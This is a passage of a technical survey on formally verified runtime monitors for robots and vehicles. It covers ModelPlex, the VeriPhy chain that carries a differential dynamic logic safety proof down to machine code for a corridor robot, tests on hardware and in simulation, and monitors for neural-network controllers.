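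The monitors' accuracy was also measured in 100 simulated runs of 50 cycles with random disturbances. With perfect sensors there were no errors. With noisy sensors, 94% of the tank steps that raised no alarm were in order, and 93% of the steps that were in order raised no alarm. For a train controller the figures were 100% and 98%, but the monitor grew from 74 operators to 206. The deviations missed in the tank were not necessarily dangerous, since the controller was proved safe for every value the sensor tolerance allows. The false alarms are a real drawback, because each one switches a working machine to its fallback.

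Real sensors also violate the assumption that errors stay within Δ. Ferguson (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mentions drones whose lost telemetry produces spurious readings, so engineers have to tune the monitors by hand. Mitsch and Platzer leave such outliers to sensor fusion, the software that combines several sensors and discards implausible values, so that software must also work correctly. ModelPlex cannot derive a monitor without a precise model of the surroundings. For such cases, *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (2025) learns the monitor through queries instead.

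The most realistic test of the approach so far used the driving software Autoware. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Daisuke Ishii verified a model of a car that steers towards a waypoint, wrote a monitor by hand in the style of ModelPlex, and applied it to 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Each task ran in both a simple simulator and a more detailed one. Ishii split the recordings into segments, each leading to one waypoint, and counted the waypoint as reached if the car came within 0.2 metres of it at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the planned speed.

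| Outcome | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed every check and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Passed every check and missed it | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Failed a check and missed it | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Failed a check but reached it | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Started outside the model's initial conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The zeros were observed in Autoware and do not follow from the proof, which shows only that some sequence of control choices leads to the waypoint. The false alarms in the fourth row depend on the chosen tolerances. When Ishii widened the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s, they rose to 4.5% and 6.4%. About one stretch in ten began in a state the theorem does not cover. The monitor ran on recordings after each drive, so no fallback ever took control.

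## A corridor robot: from proved model to machine code with VeriPhy

Ishii's monitor examined drives after they ended. A monitor that takes control of a moving machine has to run on the machine's processor, which a ModelPlex formula cannot do by itself. The formula is correct for real numbers, as Platzer points out, but a processor computes with words of 32 or 64 bits, and that arithmetic can overflow. The formula also needs a program around it to read the sensors, call the controller and command the motors, and a mistake in that program would be as dangerous as a mistake in the formula.

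VeriPhy is a chain of tools that generates this program from a verified model, compiles it to machine code and proves at every stage that the safety result carries over. The user supplies the verified model and an untrusted controller. Besides KeYmaera X, the chain uses two general-purpose proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, and CakeML, a functional programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof in HOL4. Bohrer and colleagues applied the whole chain to the corridor robot.

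| Stage | Theorem | Prover | Scope of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Every run of the model keeps d ≥ 0 | KeYmaera X | this model |
| Sandbox | Every run of the sandbox keeps d ≥ 0 | KeYmaera X, with a second check by a checker verified in Isabelle/HOL | this model, automatic |
| Intervals | Every run on machine words has a matching run on real numbers | Isabelle/HOL | all models |
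| CakeML program | Every run of the program is a run of the sandbox, or ends early for a stated reason | HOL4 | all models |
| Machine code | The machine code behaves like the CakeML program | HOL4 | all CakeML programs |

The chain needs several provers because no single one could handle every step. KeYmaera X can prove a hybrid program safe, but it cannot express a theorem about running the same program on machine words. Isabelle/HOL can, and Bohrer and colleagues chose it for its libraries on differential equations and machine words. But in 2018 Isabelle's tools could not yet produce verified machine code, so the last stages were done in HOL4.

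### The sandbox program

The sandbox is the program that runs the untrusted controller, checks its output and substitutes the fallback where needed. VeriPhy first generates it as a hybrid program, so that KeYmaera X can prove it safe. For the corridor robot it looks like this, with comments on the right:

```
V := *; ε := *; d := *; t := *;          read constants and sensors
?(d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0);                check the starting conditions
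(
  t⁺ := *; v⁺ := *; d⁺ := d;             call the untrusted controller
  ( ?ctrlMon  ∪  (t⁺ := 0; v⁺ := 0) );   accept its decision, or stop
  t := t⁺; v := v⁺;                      act
  d⁺ := *; t⁺ := *;                      sense
  ?plantMon;                             check the motion
  d := d⁺; t := t⁺                       store the readings
)*
```

An arbitrary assignment here stands for anything the program does not decide itself. In the sensing step, it stands for new readings. In `v⁺ := *`, it stands for the untrusted controller, which may return any speed, so the proof covers a neural network as well as a controller written by hand. The program no longer contains the differential equation. The sandbox reads where the robot is and tests the result, rather than calculating where the robot should be.

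The abbreviation `ctrlMon` is the controller monitor. ModelPlex derives it from the robot's controller in the same way as for the water tank:

`((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ ε ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d`

The large bracket contains the model's drive and stop branches. The other conditions check that the constants are not negative, the stopwatch restarts and the decision leaves the measured distance unchanged. With V = 250 mm/s and ε = 220 ms, a request for full speed passes at 60 mm from the wall and fails at 50 mm. A request to stop passes at any distance, and a request to reverse or to drive at 300 mm/s always fails.

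The check on the motion is looser than the tank's. An exact check would demand d⁺ = d − vt⁺, which a real distance sensor would soon violate. VeriPhy instead builds the plant monitor, `plantMon`, from the two conditions on the motion that the safety proof used, the domain t ≤ ε and the differential invariant d ≥ v(ε − t), and applies them to the new readings:

`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε  ∧  d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)`

Suppose the robot is 100 mm from the wall, sets its speed to 250 mm/s and takes its next readings after 200 ms. By the exact solution, it should now be 50 mm from the wall. The plant monitor accepts any reading of at least 5 mm, which is how far the robot could travel in the remaining 20 ms, so readings of 45 or 58 mm pass. If someone has pushed a box towards the robot and the reading is 3 mm, the monitor reports a violation, although the robot has not yet touched the box.

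The plant monitor sets no upper limit on d⁺ and does not compare it with the previous distance. This allows the robot to follow an obstacle that moves away, but it also lets some sensor faults through. Suppose the wall is 30 mm away, but the sensor misses it and returns 2,000 mm. The reading passes, the controller monitor permits full speed, and the robot hits the wall after 0.12 seconds. An exact check would have rejected the jump. VeriPhy's theorem excludes this case only by assuming that the sensors are right.

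### Why the sandbox is safe

The safety proof combines three facts, each a formula of dL. In these formulas, J is the loop invariant, Q is the domain of the motion, x stands for all the old values, and x⁺ stands for all the new values.

```
Monitor correctness:        ctrlMon → ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ Q)
Plant monitor correctness:  ctrlMon → [?plantMon] J
Fallback correctness:       J → [x⁺ := fallback(x)] ctrlMon
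```

Monitor correctness means that any decision that passes the controller monitor is one the verified controller could have made. Plant monitor correctness means that if the decision passed the controller monitor and the new readings pass the plant monitor, then J holds for the new readings. Fallback correctness means that whenever J holds, the fallback's decision passes the controller monitor. The robot's fallback sets v⁺ = 0 and t⁺ = 0, which satisfies the formula above at any distance.

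The proof is an induction over the cycles of the sandbox. J is true before the first cycle, because the program has just tested the starting conditions. Suppose J is true at the start of some later cycle. If the sandbox accepts the untrusted controller's decision, that decision has passed `ctrlMon`. If the sandbox stops the robot instead, fallback correctness ensures that `ctrlMon` is true all the same. Plant monitor correctness then makes J true of the new readings, as long as they pass the plant monitor, and the next cycle can begin. J implies d ≥ 0, so the result is

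`d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0  →  [sandbox] d ≥ 0`

Plant monitor correctness depends on monitor correctness, although this argument does not appear to use it. The inequality d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺) protects the robot only if v is not negative. With v = −250 mm/s and t⁺ = 0, the inequality would allow a distance of −55 mm, which is inside the wall. Monitor correctness excludes this case because the verified controller never picks a negative speed.

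In dL a failed test discards the run, so the theorem covers only runs in which the plant monitor never fails. A sandbox whose plant monitor failed in every cycle would satisfy the theorem but be useless. The distance test d ≥ εV in the controller monitor prevents this in the robot's sandbox. Without that test the theorem would still be true, but the robot could set off at full speed from 40 mm and hit the wall after 0.16 seconds, before the next reading. With the test, motion that follows the model always passes the plant monitor, because the model's proof established d ≥ v(ε − t) throughout the motion. An alarm from the plant monitor therefore means that the robot, its surroundings or its sensors have departed from the model.

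The theorem does not fix V and ε, so a faster robot or a slower processor needs new values but no new proof. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) similarly verified a reusable model of a vehicle that accelerates and follows curved paths. If another vehicle can be described by changing only the parameter values, VeriPhy can generate its monitor without further manual proof.

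### Rechecking the proof outside KeYmaera X

So far the sandbox's safety depends on a proof in KeYmaera X, but the next stage needs the same result in Isabelle/HOL. VeriPhy exports the proof along with the theorem and checks it again in Isabelle/HOL. Copying over only the theorem and assuming it is true would require trusting KeYmaera X's core and trusting that hybrid programs mean the same thing in both provers.

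An earlier discovery shows why a second check is worthwhile. *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017) proved the axioms and rules of dL sound in Isabelle and again in Coq, another proof assistant, and the work uncovered an error in KeYmaera X's core. In dL, a program can read the rate x′ like an ordinary variable, so x = x′ is true after the assignment `x := x′`. The prover let users rename x to y and conclude that y = y′ after `y := x′`, which is usually false because y′ may have any value. The error was in the renaming code, the only part of the core that no mathematical proof had yet covered. The developers have since corrected the error, and none of the prover's existing code had relied on it.

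The exported proof is a proof term, a data structure that records every axiom, substitution and rule the proof used. The checker is a function in Isabelle/HOL that works through the proof term and returns the theorem it proves, or nothing if a step is invalid. For instance, when a step applies an axiom, the checker carries out the substitution itself and checks that no variables clash. Bohrer and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a proof term, and every claim of real arithmetic in it is true, then the theorem it returns is true under the formal definition of hybrid programs. The arithmetic condition is needed because the checker does not re-verify results from outside solvers.

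To reach this result, Bohrer and colleagues extended the 2017 soundness proof to features that practical proofs need, such as arbitrary assignments and systems of differential equations. This added about 7,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL to the original 15,000. The checker supports all the sandbox proofs in their paper, but not everything that KeYmaera X can do.

Those proofs have on the order of 200,000 steps. Trials with shorter proofs suggested that checking proofs of this length inside Isabelle/HOL would take days. Bohrer and colleagues therefore translated the checker's definitions into HOL4 by hand and used CakeML to turn them into a stand-alone program, which rechecks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. The program also prints the theorem it has checked, so a person can compare it with the intended one. An unsound step in KeYmaera X's core now matters only if the separately verified checker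 also accepts it.

### Real numbers become intervals of machine words

The sandbox theorem is still about real numbers. To run the sandbox on a processor, VeriPhy keeps its text but gives the symbols a second meaning, in which each variable holds an interval whose lower and upper bounds are 32-bit words.

Comparing two intervals can give true, false or unknown. Bohrer and colleagues illustrate this with π, which lies between 3 and 4, and e, which lies between 2 and 3. The comparison π < e is false because π is at least 3 and e is at most 3. The comparison π < e + 3 is true because π is at most 4 and e + 3 is at least 5. For π < e + 1, both sides lie between 3 and 4, so the result is unknown, although tighter bounds would show it to be true.

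For the robot's distance test, this means that a ≥ b is true if the lower bound of a is at least the upper bound of b, false if the upper bound of a is below the lower bound of b, and unknown otherwise. The same caution applies to logical connectives. "P and Q" is true only if both parts are true, and false if either is false. "P or Q" is true if either part is true, even if the other is unknown.

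The words hold whole numbers, so the choice of units is important. The robot's clock counts milliseconds. Bohrer and colleagues therefore measure speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, because a millimetre per second multiplied by a millisecond is exactly one micrometre. The threshold εV becomes

`220 ms × 250 mm/s = 55,000 µm`

which is the familiar 5.5 cm. The greatest distance in their experiments was 75 cm, or 750,000 µm, which takes 20 bits. A 32-bit word could hold distances up to about two kilometres in the same units.

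Suppose now that the distance sensor may be wrong by 30 mm in either direction, and that the untrusted controller asks for full speed. The test d ≥ εV then has these results (in µm):

| Reading | Interval for d | d ≥ 55,000 | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90,000 | 60,000 to 120,000 | true | the robot may drive |
| 70,000 | 40,000 to 100,000 | unknown | the fallback stops the robot |
| 20,000 | −10,000 to 50,000 | false | the fallback stops the robot |

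VeriPhy's sandbox puts no test on the stop branch because the value of `ctrlMon` can be unknown. An ordinary "if ctrlMon then accept, else stop" would run the stop branch only if ¬ctrlMon were true. At a reading of 70,000 µm, neither `ctrlMon` nor its negation is definitely true, so neither branch could run. The safety theorem already permits stopping in any cycle, so the program can take the stop branch for "unknown" as well as "false" without a new proof.

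In the experiments, the robot used VeriPhy's implementation, where every sensor reading enters as a single point, an interval with equal lower and upper bounds. Bohrer and colleagues mention wider intervals only as a possibility in principle. With single points in the normal range, every comparison is either true or false. Wider intervals would require a change to the controller monitor. Under the rules in *Interval Arithmetic on 32-bit Words* (Bohrer 2025), an equation is true only if both sides are the same single point. The condition d⁺ = d would therefore be unknown whenever the distance was uncertain, and the robot would never move. A designer could safely remove that condition, since the sandbox copies d into d⁺ anyway.

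### Overflow and rounding

Overflow can make a correct formula unsafe. Suppose a car has a top speed of 30 m/s and a control cycle of 100 ms, and its designers measure distance in nanometres. Its threshold εV is three metres, or 3,000,000,000 nm, which exceeds the largest signed 32-bit number, 2,147,483,647. Ordinary machine multiplication would wrap around to −1,294,967,296. An obstacle one metre away would then pass the test d ≥ εV, and the controller would allow the car to drive into it.

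VeriPhy's arithmetic reserves two words as infinities, which mean "at least this large" and "at most this small". Each addition or multiplication first widens its inputs to 64 bits, where the result always fits. If the result lies outside the 32-bit range, the corresponding infinity replaces it. For the car, the product becomes positive infinity, so the test is false for an obstacle one metre away and the car brakes. If the obstacle is five metres away, both sides of the test become positive infinity and the result is unknown, so the car brakes unnecessarily. Unsuitable units can therefore make a machine stop too often but cannot let an unsafe decision pass the test.

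The real value must also always lie within the bounds. When a calculation adds a positive and a negative infinity, the real sum could be anything, so the lower bound becomes negative infinity and the upper bound positive infinity. For a product, Bohrer's rules multiply all four pairs of bounds and keep the smallest and largest results. For example, if v = 250 mm/s, ε = 220 ms and the clock reading t⁺ is between 198 and 202 ms, the remaining time is between 18 and 22 ms, so the plant monitor's term v(ε − t⁺) lies between 4,500 and 5,500 µm. Comparing this term with a measured distance of 5,000 µm would give "unknown", which for the plant monitor counts as a violation.

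Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that this arithmetic is sound, in three steps. For every expression, the computed interval contains the real value. For every formula, a result of true or false agrees with the result on real numbers, and "unknown" permits no conclusion. Every run of a program on intervals has a matching run on real numbers, which starts from the actual values and ends inside the final intervals. The sandbox theorem covers this run on real numbers, so the run ends in a safe state.

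The third step guarantees only that some real state inside the final intervals is safe. If each interval is a single point, only one real state fits, so that state must be the actual one. Wider intervals also contain other states, so showing that the actual state is safe would require a further argument.

Bohrer and colleagues chose integers over floating-point numbers because all processors and compilers support them, their behaviour is predictable, and the soundness proof stays manageable. Their slides list floating-point intervals as future work.

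### The CakeML program and its six external functions

The sandbox can now calculate, but it still contains arbitrary assignments, an open choice between accepting and stopping, and a loop that may end at any time. The CakeML program replaces each of these with something a computer can do. It accepts the untrusted controller's decision if `ctrlMon` is definitely true and otherwise uses the fallback. Sensor readings, control decisions and the signal to end the loop come from external functions, which the user of VeriPhy writes in a language such as C. There are six of them:

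| Function | Task | For the corridor robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `ffiConst` | return the constants | V and ε |
| `ffiSense` | return the sensor readings | distance and time |
| `ffiExtCtrl` | return the untrusted controller's decision | the requested speed |
| `ffiActuate` | carry out the chosen decision | set the motors' speed |
| `ffiStop` | decide whether to end the loop | a user's request or a flat battery |
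| `ffiViolation` | leave the loop after a failed plant check | pass control to the user's emergency code |

VeriPhy generates an empty C function for each task, and the user fills it in with calls to the drivers. For this robot, `ffiSense` needs two lines, one for the distance and one for the time. Nothing verifies this C code, but about 150 lines of HOL4 specify how it must behave for the proof to apply.

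The specification represents the outside world as a record of the true values of everything the sensors measure. `ffiSense` must return exactly these values. `ffiStop` takes its answers from an oracle, a source of replies that the specification does not constrain. The untrusted controller has its own oracle, so the CakeML proof, like the proof of the sandbox, does not depend on the controller's decisions. The specification also sets technical conventions, such as requiring the program to pass `ffiSense` an array with room for one word per sensor, and the proof has to show that the program always does this.

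A failed plant check ends the loop. The hybrid program discards such a run, but a real robot is still moving at that point. The CakeML program reports the violation and returns control to the user's own code, which can brake or take another emergency measure. That code is unverified and, as with the tank's fallback after a rejected motion, no theorem guarantees that it will succeed.

CakeML reclaims unused memory automatically, which can interrupt a program at an unpredictable moment. If an interruption stretched a cycle beyond 220 ms, the plant monitor's condition t⁺ ≤ ε would fail. The program therefore reclaims memory once in every cycle, after the plant check. This takes negligible time because each cycle uses so little memory.

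Bohrer and colleagues proved in HOL4 that a run of this program can end in three ways, assuming that `ffiStop` eventually ends the loop. If the starting conditions fail, the program stops immediately without changing anything. If `ffiStop` ends the loop, the whole run is a run of the sandbox on intervals. If the plant monitor fails, the run follows the sandbox up to the last command to the motors, and the program reports the violation at the first failed check. The proof is an induction over the program's cycles and applies to every sandbox that VeriPhy generates, so a new robot needs no new work in HOL4.

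The CakeML compiler then produces machine code for ARM or x64 processors. Its correctness theorem carries these results over to the machine code, except that the program may also exit because it has run out of memory. An earlier toolchain, High-Assurance SPIRAL, also turned ModelPlex monitors into x64 machine code. According to Bohrer and colleagues, its verification did not cover the change to interval arithmetic or the compilation.

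### The end-to-end guarantee

Together, the theorems show that a completed run of the machine code corresponds to a run of the CakeML program, which corresponds to a run of the sandbox on intervals. That run has a matching run on real numbers, and KeYmaera X has proved that every such run ends with d ≥ 0. This result is about the state in which the loop ends, but `ffiStop` may end the loop after any cycle, so the result applies to the readings of every completed cycle. Between readings, safety still depends on the robot moving as the model describes, as it did for the water tank.

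The final theorem, in full, requires the following conditions:

1. KeYmaera X has proved the model safe by means of a loop invariant, and the arithmetic solvers answered correctly.
2. The starting conditions are true when the program begins. For the robot these are d ≥ 0, V ≥ 0 and ε ≥ 0.
3. The sensors return the true distance and time, and all six external functions behave as the HOL4 specification describes.
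4. The untrusted controller does not interfere with the sandbox's memory.
5. The plant monitor passes in every cycle, which includes the requirement that no cycle lasts longer than ε.
6. `ffiStop` eventually ends the loop.
7. The program does not run out of memory, and the processor and its initial state satisfy the CakeML compiler's standard assumptions.

Under these conditions, the robot is on the near side of the obstacle when the machine code finishes, whatever speeds the untrusted controller requested.

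## VeriPhy on real hardware: tests, trusted parts and assumptions

Bohrer and colleagues ran the finished machine code on a GoPiGo3, a small commercial robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. It has two motors, a top speed of 25 cm/s and a laser that measures the distance ahead. The theorem already rules out unsafe decisions in the model, so the tests checked whether the sandbox leaves the robot free enough to be useful and whether the model's simplifications cause problems on this robot.

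Two of those simplifications needed care. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed, so Bohrer and colleagues built that margin into the sensed distance. The model also limits each control cycle to 220 ms. This left no slack, since real cycles took 180 to 220 ms, mostly because the manufacturer supplied the distance sensor's driver only in Python.

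In each run the robot started at rest 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight at it at a fixed speed of 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. Two hand-written programs were each tested as the untrusted controller. One stopped the robot in time without triggering the controller monitor. The other jumped to full speed as the robot approached the obstacle. The monitor rejected its request about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, the fallback took over, and the robot came to rest about 2.6 cm away. The rejection came below the 5.5 cm threshold because the robot checks its distance only once per cycle, and at full speed it covers 4.5 to 5.5 cm between checks. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. The robot also stopped before reaching an obstacle that moved toward it.

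Bohrer and colleagues used a simulation for the harsher cases. Under a small sensor disturbance, the plant monitor passed and the robot stayed safe. A large disturbance, or an obstacle that moved maliciously, caused a plant violation, and the fallback took over. The paper is inconsistent about what happened next. According to the text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but according to the plot's caption, the environment caused collisions in the runs with a plant violation. The caption fits the theorem better, since stopping does not protect a robot from an obstacle that drives into it.

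These experiments show that the chain's code runs fast enough on cheap hardware and intervenes at the right moment. They provide little evidence about false alarms, because the paper plots individual runs and gives no alarm rate. VeriPhy also generated sandboxes for a train controller and for a vehicle with controlled acceleration, but the 2018 experiments used only the corridor robot.

### A sensor that errs by three centimetres

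The laser's readings can be off by up to 3 cm in either direction, depending on temperature and voltage. When it reads 5.5 cm, the true distance may be only 2.5 cm, which the robot covers at full speed in 0.1 seconds, less than half a cycle. The proof treats every reading as exact. Bohrer and colleagues left a safety margin of about 3 cm for sensor and motor errors as an engineering precaution, but the theorem does not cover it. The robot's resting distance was 2.6 cm, less than the sensor's largest error.

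If VeriPhy represented each reading r as the interval from r − 3 cm to r + 3 cm, the distance test would be definitely true only for readings of at least 8.5 cm, up from the current driving threshold of 5.5 cm. The robot would then often stop earlier than necessary. If the sensor read 3 cm too low, the robot would not drive at a true distance just under 11.5 cm.

The plant monitor would need the same treatment, and it can demand a still larger margin. With the interval, its condition on the next reading r⁺ becomes

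`r⁺ − 3 ≥ v(ε − t⁺)`

If the sensor's error is the same at both readings, then r⁺ = r − vt⁺, and the condition reduces to r ≥ vε + 3. At full speed this is the same 8.5 cm, so the plant monitor raises no false alarms. If the error can change from 3 cm too high to 3 cm too low within one cycle, r⁺ may be 6 cm lower than r − vt⁺, and the threshold must be 14.5 cm to rule out false alarms. Temperature and voltage usually change slowly, so 8.5 cm is probably closer to what this robot needs.

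An interval of this width does not help when the laser misses the obstacle. The laser's typical indoor detection rate is about 94%, so the faulty 2,000 mm reading in the earlier example, which passes the plant monitor, is a realistic risk.

### What has to be trusted

Using several provers enlarges the trusted base. A fault in any of the following parts could undermine the final theorem.

| Trusted part | Possible fault | What limits the risk |
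| --- | --- | --- |
| Cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines | a prover accepts a false theorem | long use and testing |
| Definitions translated by hand from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 | the two provers reason about different things | automatic translation, as future work |
| Parser for exported proofs | the checker reads a different proof from the intended one | the parser is simple, and the checker prints the theorem it proved |
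| Solvers for real arithmetic | a false inequality enters the proof | solvers that return proofs, once they can handle large problems |
| Drivers and other external functions | a wrong reading or motor command | a written specification, but no proof about the code |
| Memory isolation | the untrusted controller overwrites the sandbox's data | separate research on verified isolation |

The table omits KeYmaera X because a second checker rechecks its proofs. The hand translation deserves more suspicion than its one line suggests. Isabelle/HOL has type classes, which let one definition serve several kinds of object. HOL4 lacks them, so Bohrer and colleagues had to imitate them manually.

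Memory isolation would matter more with a learned controller than it did in these tests. A hand-written controller for the corridor robot needs only a few lines of code that a person can read. A neural network usually runs inside a large numerical library, and a stray write from that library could change the stored distance or the monitor's verdict. An operating system can keep the controller and the monitor in separate memory, but it then becomes part of the trusted base.

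The safety guarantee ends if a plant violation occurs or the program runs out of memory. If memory runs out, the motors may keep their last speed unless something else cuts the power. Bohrer and colleagues suggest generating code that never allocates memory while it runs. The theorem also does not guarantee progress, since a robot that never leaves its starting point always satisfies d ≥ 0.

### Following waypoints on curved paths

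The 2019 waypoint study addressed three gaps in the corridor model: progress, curved motion and limited acceleration. Bohrer and colleagues modelled a vehicle that drives along straight lines and circular arcs towards a series of waypoints. Each waypoint has a position, a curvature k for the path to it, and a lowest and highest speed for arrival. The vehicle counts as safe if it stays within a fixed tolerance w of the path and arrives at a permitted speed. Collision avoidance then depends on the planner that chose the waypoints, and the proof assumes that this planner is correct.

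Real vehicles never follow an arc exactly, so the model widens each arc into a band. The main condition in the controller predicts whether the vehicle can still slow down in time. Let v be the current speed, a the proposed acceleration, B the maximum braking rate, h the highest speed allowed at the waypoint, and T the longest control cycle. If the vehicle is above the speed limit, or would exceed it within the cycle, the controller may choose a only if the waypoint is at least this far ahead:

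`(1 + |k|w)² · (vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − h²)/2B) + w`

The second bracket is the distance covered in the coming cycle plus the distance needed to brake to h afterwards. It matches CESAR's formula for the train, except that the train had to stop completely. The factor in front allows for curves, where the inner edge of the band is shorter than the outer edge.

For example, a car is travelling at 8 m/s and is due to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a cycle of 0.1 seconds. The speed limit at the waypoint is 5 m/s, the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s², and the tolerance is one metre. On a straight road, the car covers 0.81 metres during the cycle and then needs 5.28 metres to brake from 8.2 to 5 m/s. With the tolerance, the waypoint must be at least 7.1 metres ahead. On a curve with a radius of ten metres, it must be at least 8.4 metres ahead.

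The progress theorem combines a box with a diamond:

`[(ctrl; plant)*] (v > 0 ∧ waypoint ahead → ⟨(accelerate; plant)*⟩ arrived at a permitted speed)`

If the vehicle is still moving and has not passed the waypoint, some sequence of permitted accelerations brings it there at a permitted speed, however long it has been driving. The proof uses the squared distance to the waypoint minus w², which shrinks as the vehicle approaches. The theorem guarantees that the envelope always leaves such a route available, but not that an untrusted controller will take it. The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and the progress proof took 589.

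Bohrer and colleagues tested the resulting monitor in AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than their model. They used a tolerance of one metre, three courses and five drivers. One driver was a "bang-bang" controller, which always steers hard left or hard right. Three were PD controllers, which ran at different speeds and steered in proportion to the car's deviation from the path and how fast that deviation changed. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The table gives the average speed and the share of plant checks that failed.

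| Driver | Medium turns | Tight turns | Wide, fast curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bang-bang | 36.8% at 4.3 m/s | 18.6% at 3.8 m/s | did not finish |
| PD, slow | 8.2% at 6.3 m/s | 4.0% at 4.0 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s |
| PD, medium | 8.5% at 7.2 m/s | 6.8% at 4.4 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s |
| PD, fast | 14% at 12.6 m/s | 11% at 4.7 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s |
| Human | 41.3% at 9.9 m/s | 21.1% at 9.7 m/s | 48% at 28.9 m/s |

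The controller monitor's failure rates were low, from 0.1% to 4.7%. Bohrer and colleagues observed no safety violations and concluded that the model's assumptions hold in practice. That conclusion is fair for a well-tuned controller at moderate speed, but not for the fast course, where every car that finished failed about half or more of its plant checks. The guarantee did not apply when those checks failed, so the absence of safety violations on that course is due more to the simulator and the controllers than to the proof.

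AirSim also adds no sensor error, and the theorems again assume perfect sensing. A designer can widen w to leave room for such errors, but the proof does not treat them separately. Bohrer and colleagues reported that they were moving the monitor to a hardware platform but gave no results from it.

### Learned controllers

Both VeriPhy studies used hand-written or human controllers, although the proofs would also cover a learned one. Three related projects, all connected with the US defence research agency DARPA, came close to testing VeriPhy with a learned controller, but none reports running a neural network inside VeriPhy's machine code.

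In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Ahn (2019) trained neural networks in simulation and ran them on a one-tenth-scale model car and the MRZR, a military off-road vehicle. Ahn also planned to use a verified runtime monitor that would replace unsafe actions, but left experiments with it to future work.

Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues built a monitor for the MRZR in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*. They proved a model in which the vehicle must arrive with the right position, speed and heading, and derived the monitor from it with ModelPlex. The proof took several months of work and was at least four times the size of the 2019 one. In a simple simulator, their first network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the monitor also worked.

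The real vehicle responded more slowly than the simulated one, and the network drove it badly. Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network in a more accurate simulator, and testers found that it then followed paths more closely than the existing controller. But the verified model still assumed that steering takes effect instantly, so the monitor did not fit the real MRZR, and the improved network drove without it. Retraining adapted the network to the slower response, but a proof that accounted for it would have needed a new model and perhaps months more work.

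In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) used the 2019 model's controller monitor to check a neural network trained to imitate a conventional steering controller in a racing simulator. The network kept the car close to the centre line of an L-shaped track, but the monitor raised frequent alarms. Some occurred just after the car had passed a waypoint and before the next one arrived, others when the car was correcting its course gently and did not yet point at the waypoint. With this monitor alone, the fallback would have repeatedly interrupted harmless driving.

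Lin and colleagues therefore added a second check. Flow*, a numerical tool, computes every position the car could reach in the near future, and the fallback acts only if one of them touches an obstacle or the edge of the track. On two tracks with unfamiliar curves, the network alone ran off the road, while the combined system kept the car on it. The second check makes the ride more comfortable but provides less assurance, because during a tolerated alarm the car relies only on Flow*'s short-term prediction, without the proof that it can still reach its waypoint. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the car's motion fits the model within the tolerance, and did not use the plant monitor to check this.

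### Constructive hybrid games and other pipelines

After 2019 Bohrer rebuilt the foundations of the approach on hybrid games, in which a controller plays against its environment. A proof in ordinary logic can show that the controller has a winning strategy without giving one that a computer can carry out. For example, a computer cannot always carry out the strategy "drive if d ≥ 5.5, otherwise stop", because if d is exactly 5.5, it may never be able to decide, even with ever more precise measurements. VeriPhy's arithmetic labels this case "unknown". A computable strategy could drive when d is above 5.5 and stop when d is below 5.6, with either choice allowed in the overlap. *Constructive Hybrid Games*, by Bohrer and Platzer, presents a constructive logic in which every proof that a player can win corresponds to a computable strategy.

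A cart between two players illustrates how such a proof could lead to code. In each round the opponent pushes or pulls from the left, the controller answers from the right, and the cart moves at a speed equal to the sum of the two forces:

```
(L := −1 ∪ L := 1);       the opponent chooses
(R := −1 ∪ R := 1)ᵈ;      the controller chooses
x′ = L + R                the cart moves
```

The raised d passes the choice to the other player. The controller can keep the cart in place by always choosing the opposite of L. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) proved that a winning strategy can replace the controller's choices. Here the second line becomes `R := −L`, and the result is an ordinary hybrid program with the same guarantee. Tools such as ModelPlex could then in principle handle games without being rebuilt. Bohrer and Platzer later added Kaisar, a proof language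 and checker, in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*.

Bohrer's project summary *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic* reports that follow-up work extended the end-to-end tools to these games, making the implementations more robust and supporting a wider range of models. A companion summary, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, lists tests of the original version on the Raspberry Pi robot and in AirSim. Neither summary gives test results for the rebuilt version.

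VeriPhy may still be the only chain with proofs from differential equations to machine code, although the field is too scattered to be sure. Two predecessors, ROSCoq and VeriDrone, let users model a machine, prove it safe and generate code within the proof assistant Coq. According to Bohrer and colleagues, neither generates monitors automatically or verifies the machine code. Vélus, a verified compiler for the control language Lustre, covers the step from program to machine code but does not model the physics. The more recent pipeline in *From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) translates verified timed automata into Go programs and adds runtime monitors, which caught timing errors from older components in an industrial control system. Clocks are the only continuous quantities in timed automata, so these models cannot express a braking distance. The standard Go compiler also has no correctness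 proof.

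## Adaptive cruise control: reinforcement learning within proved limits

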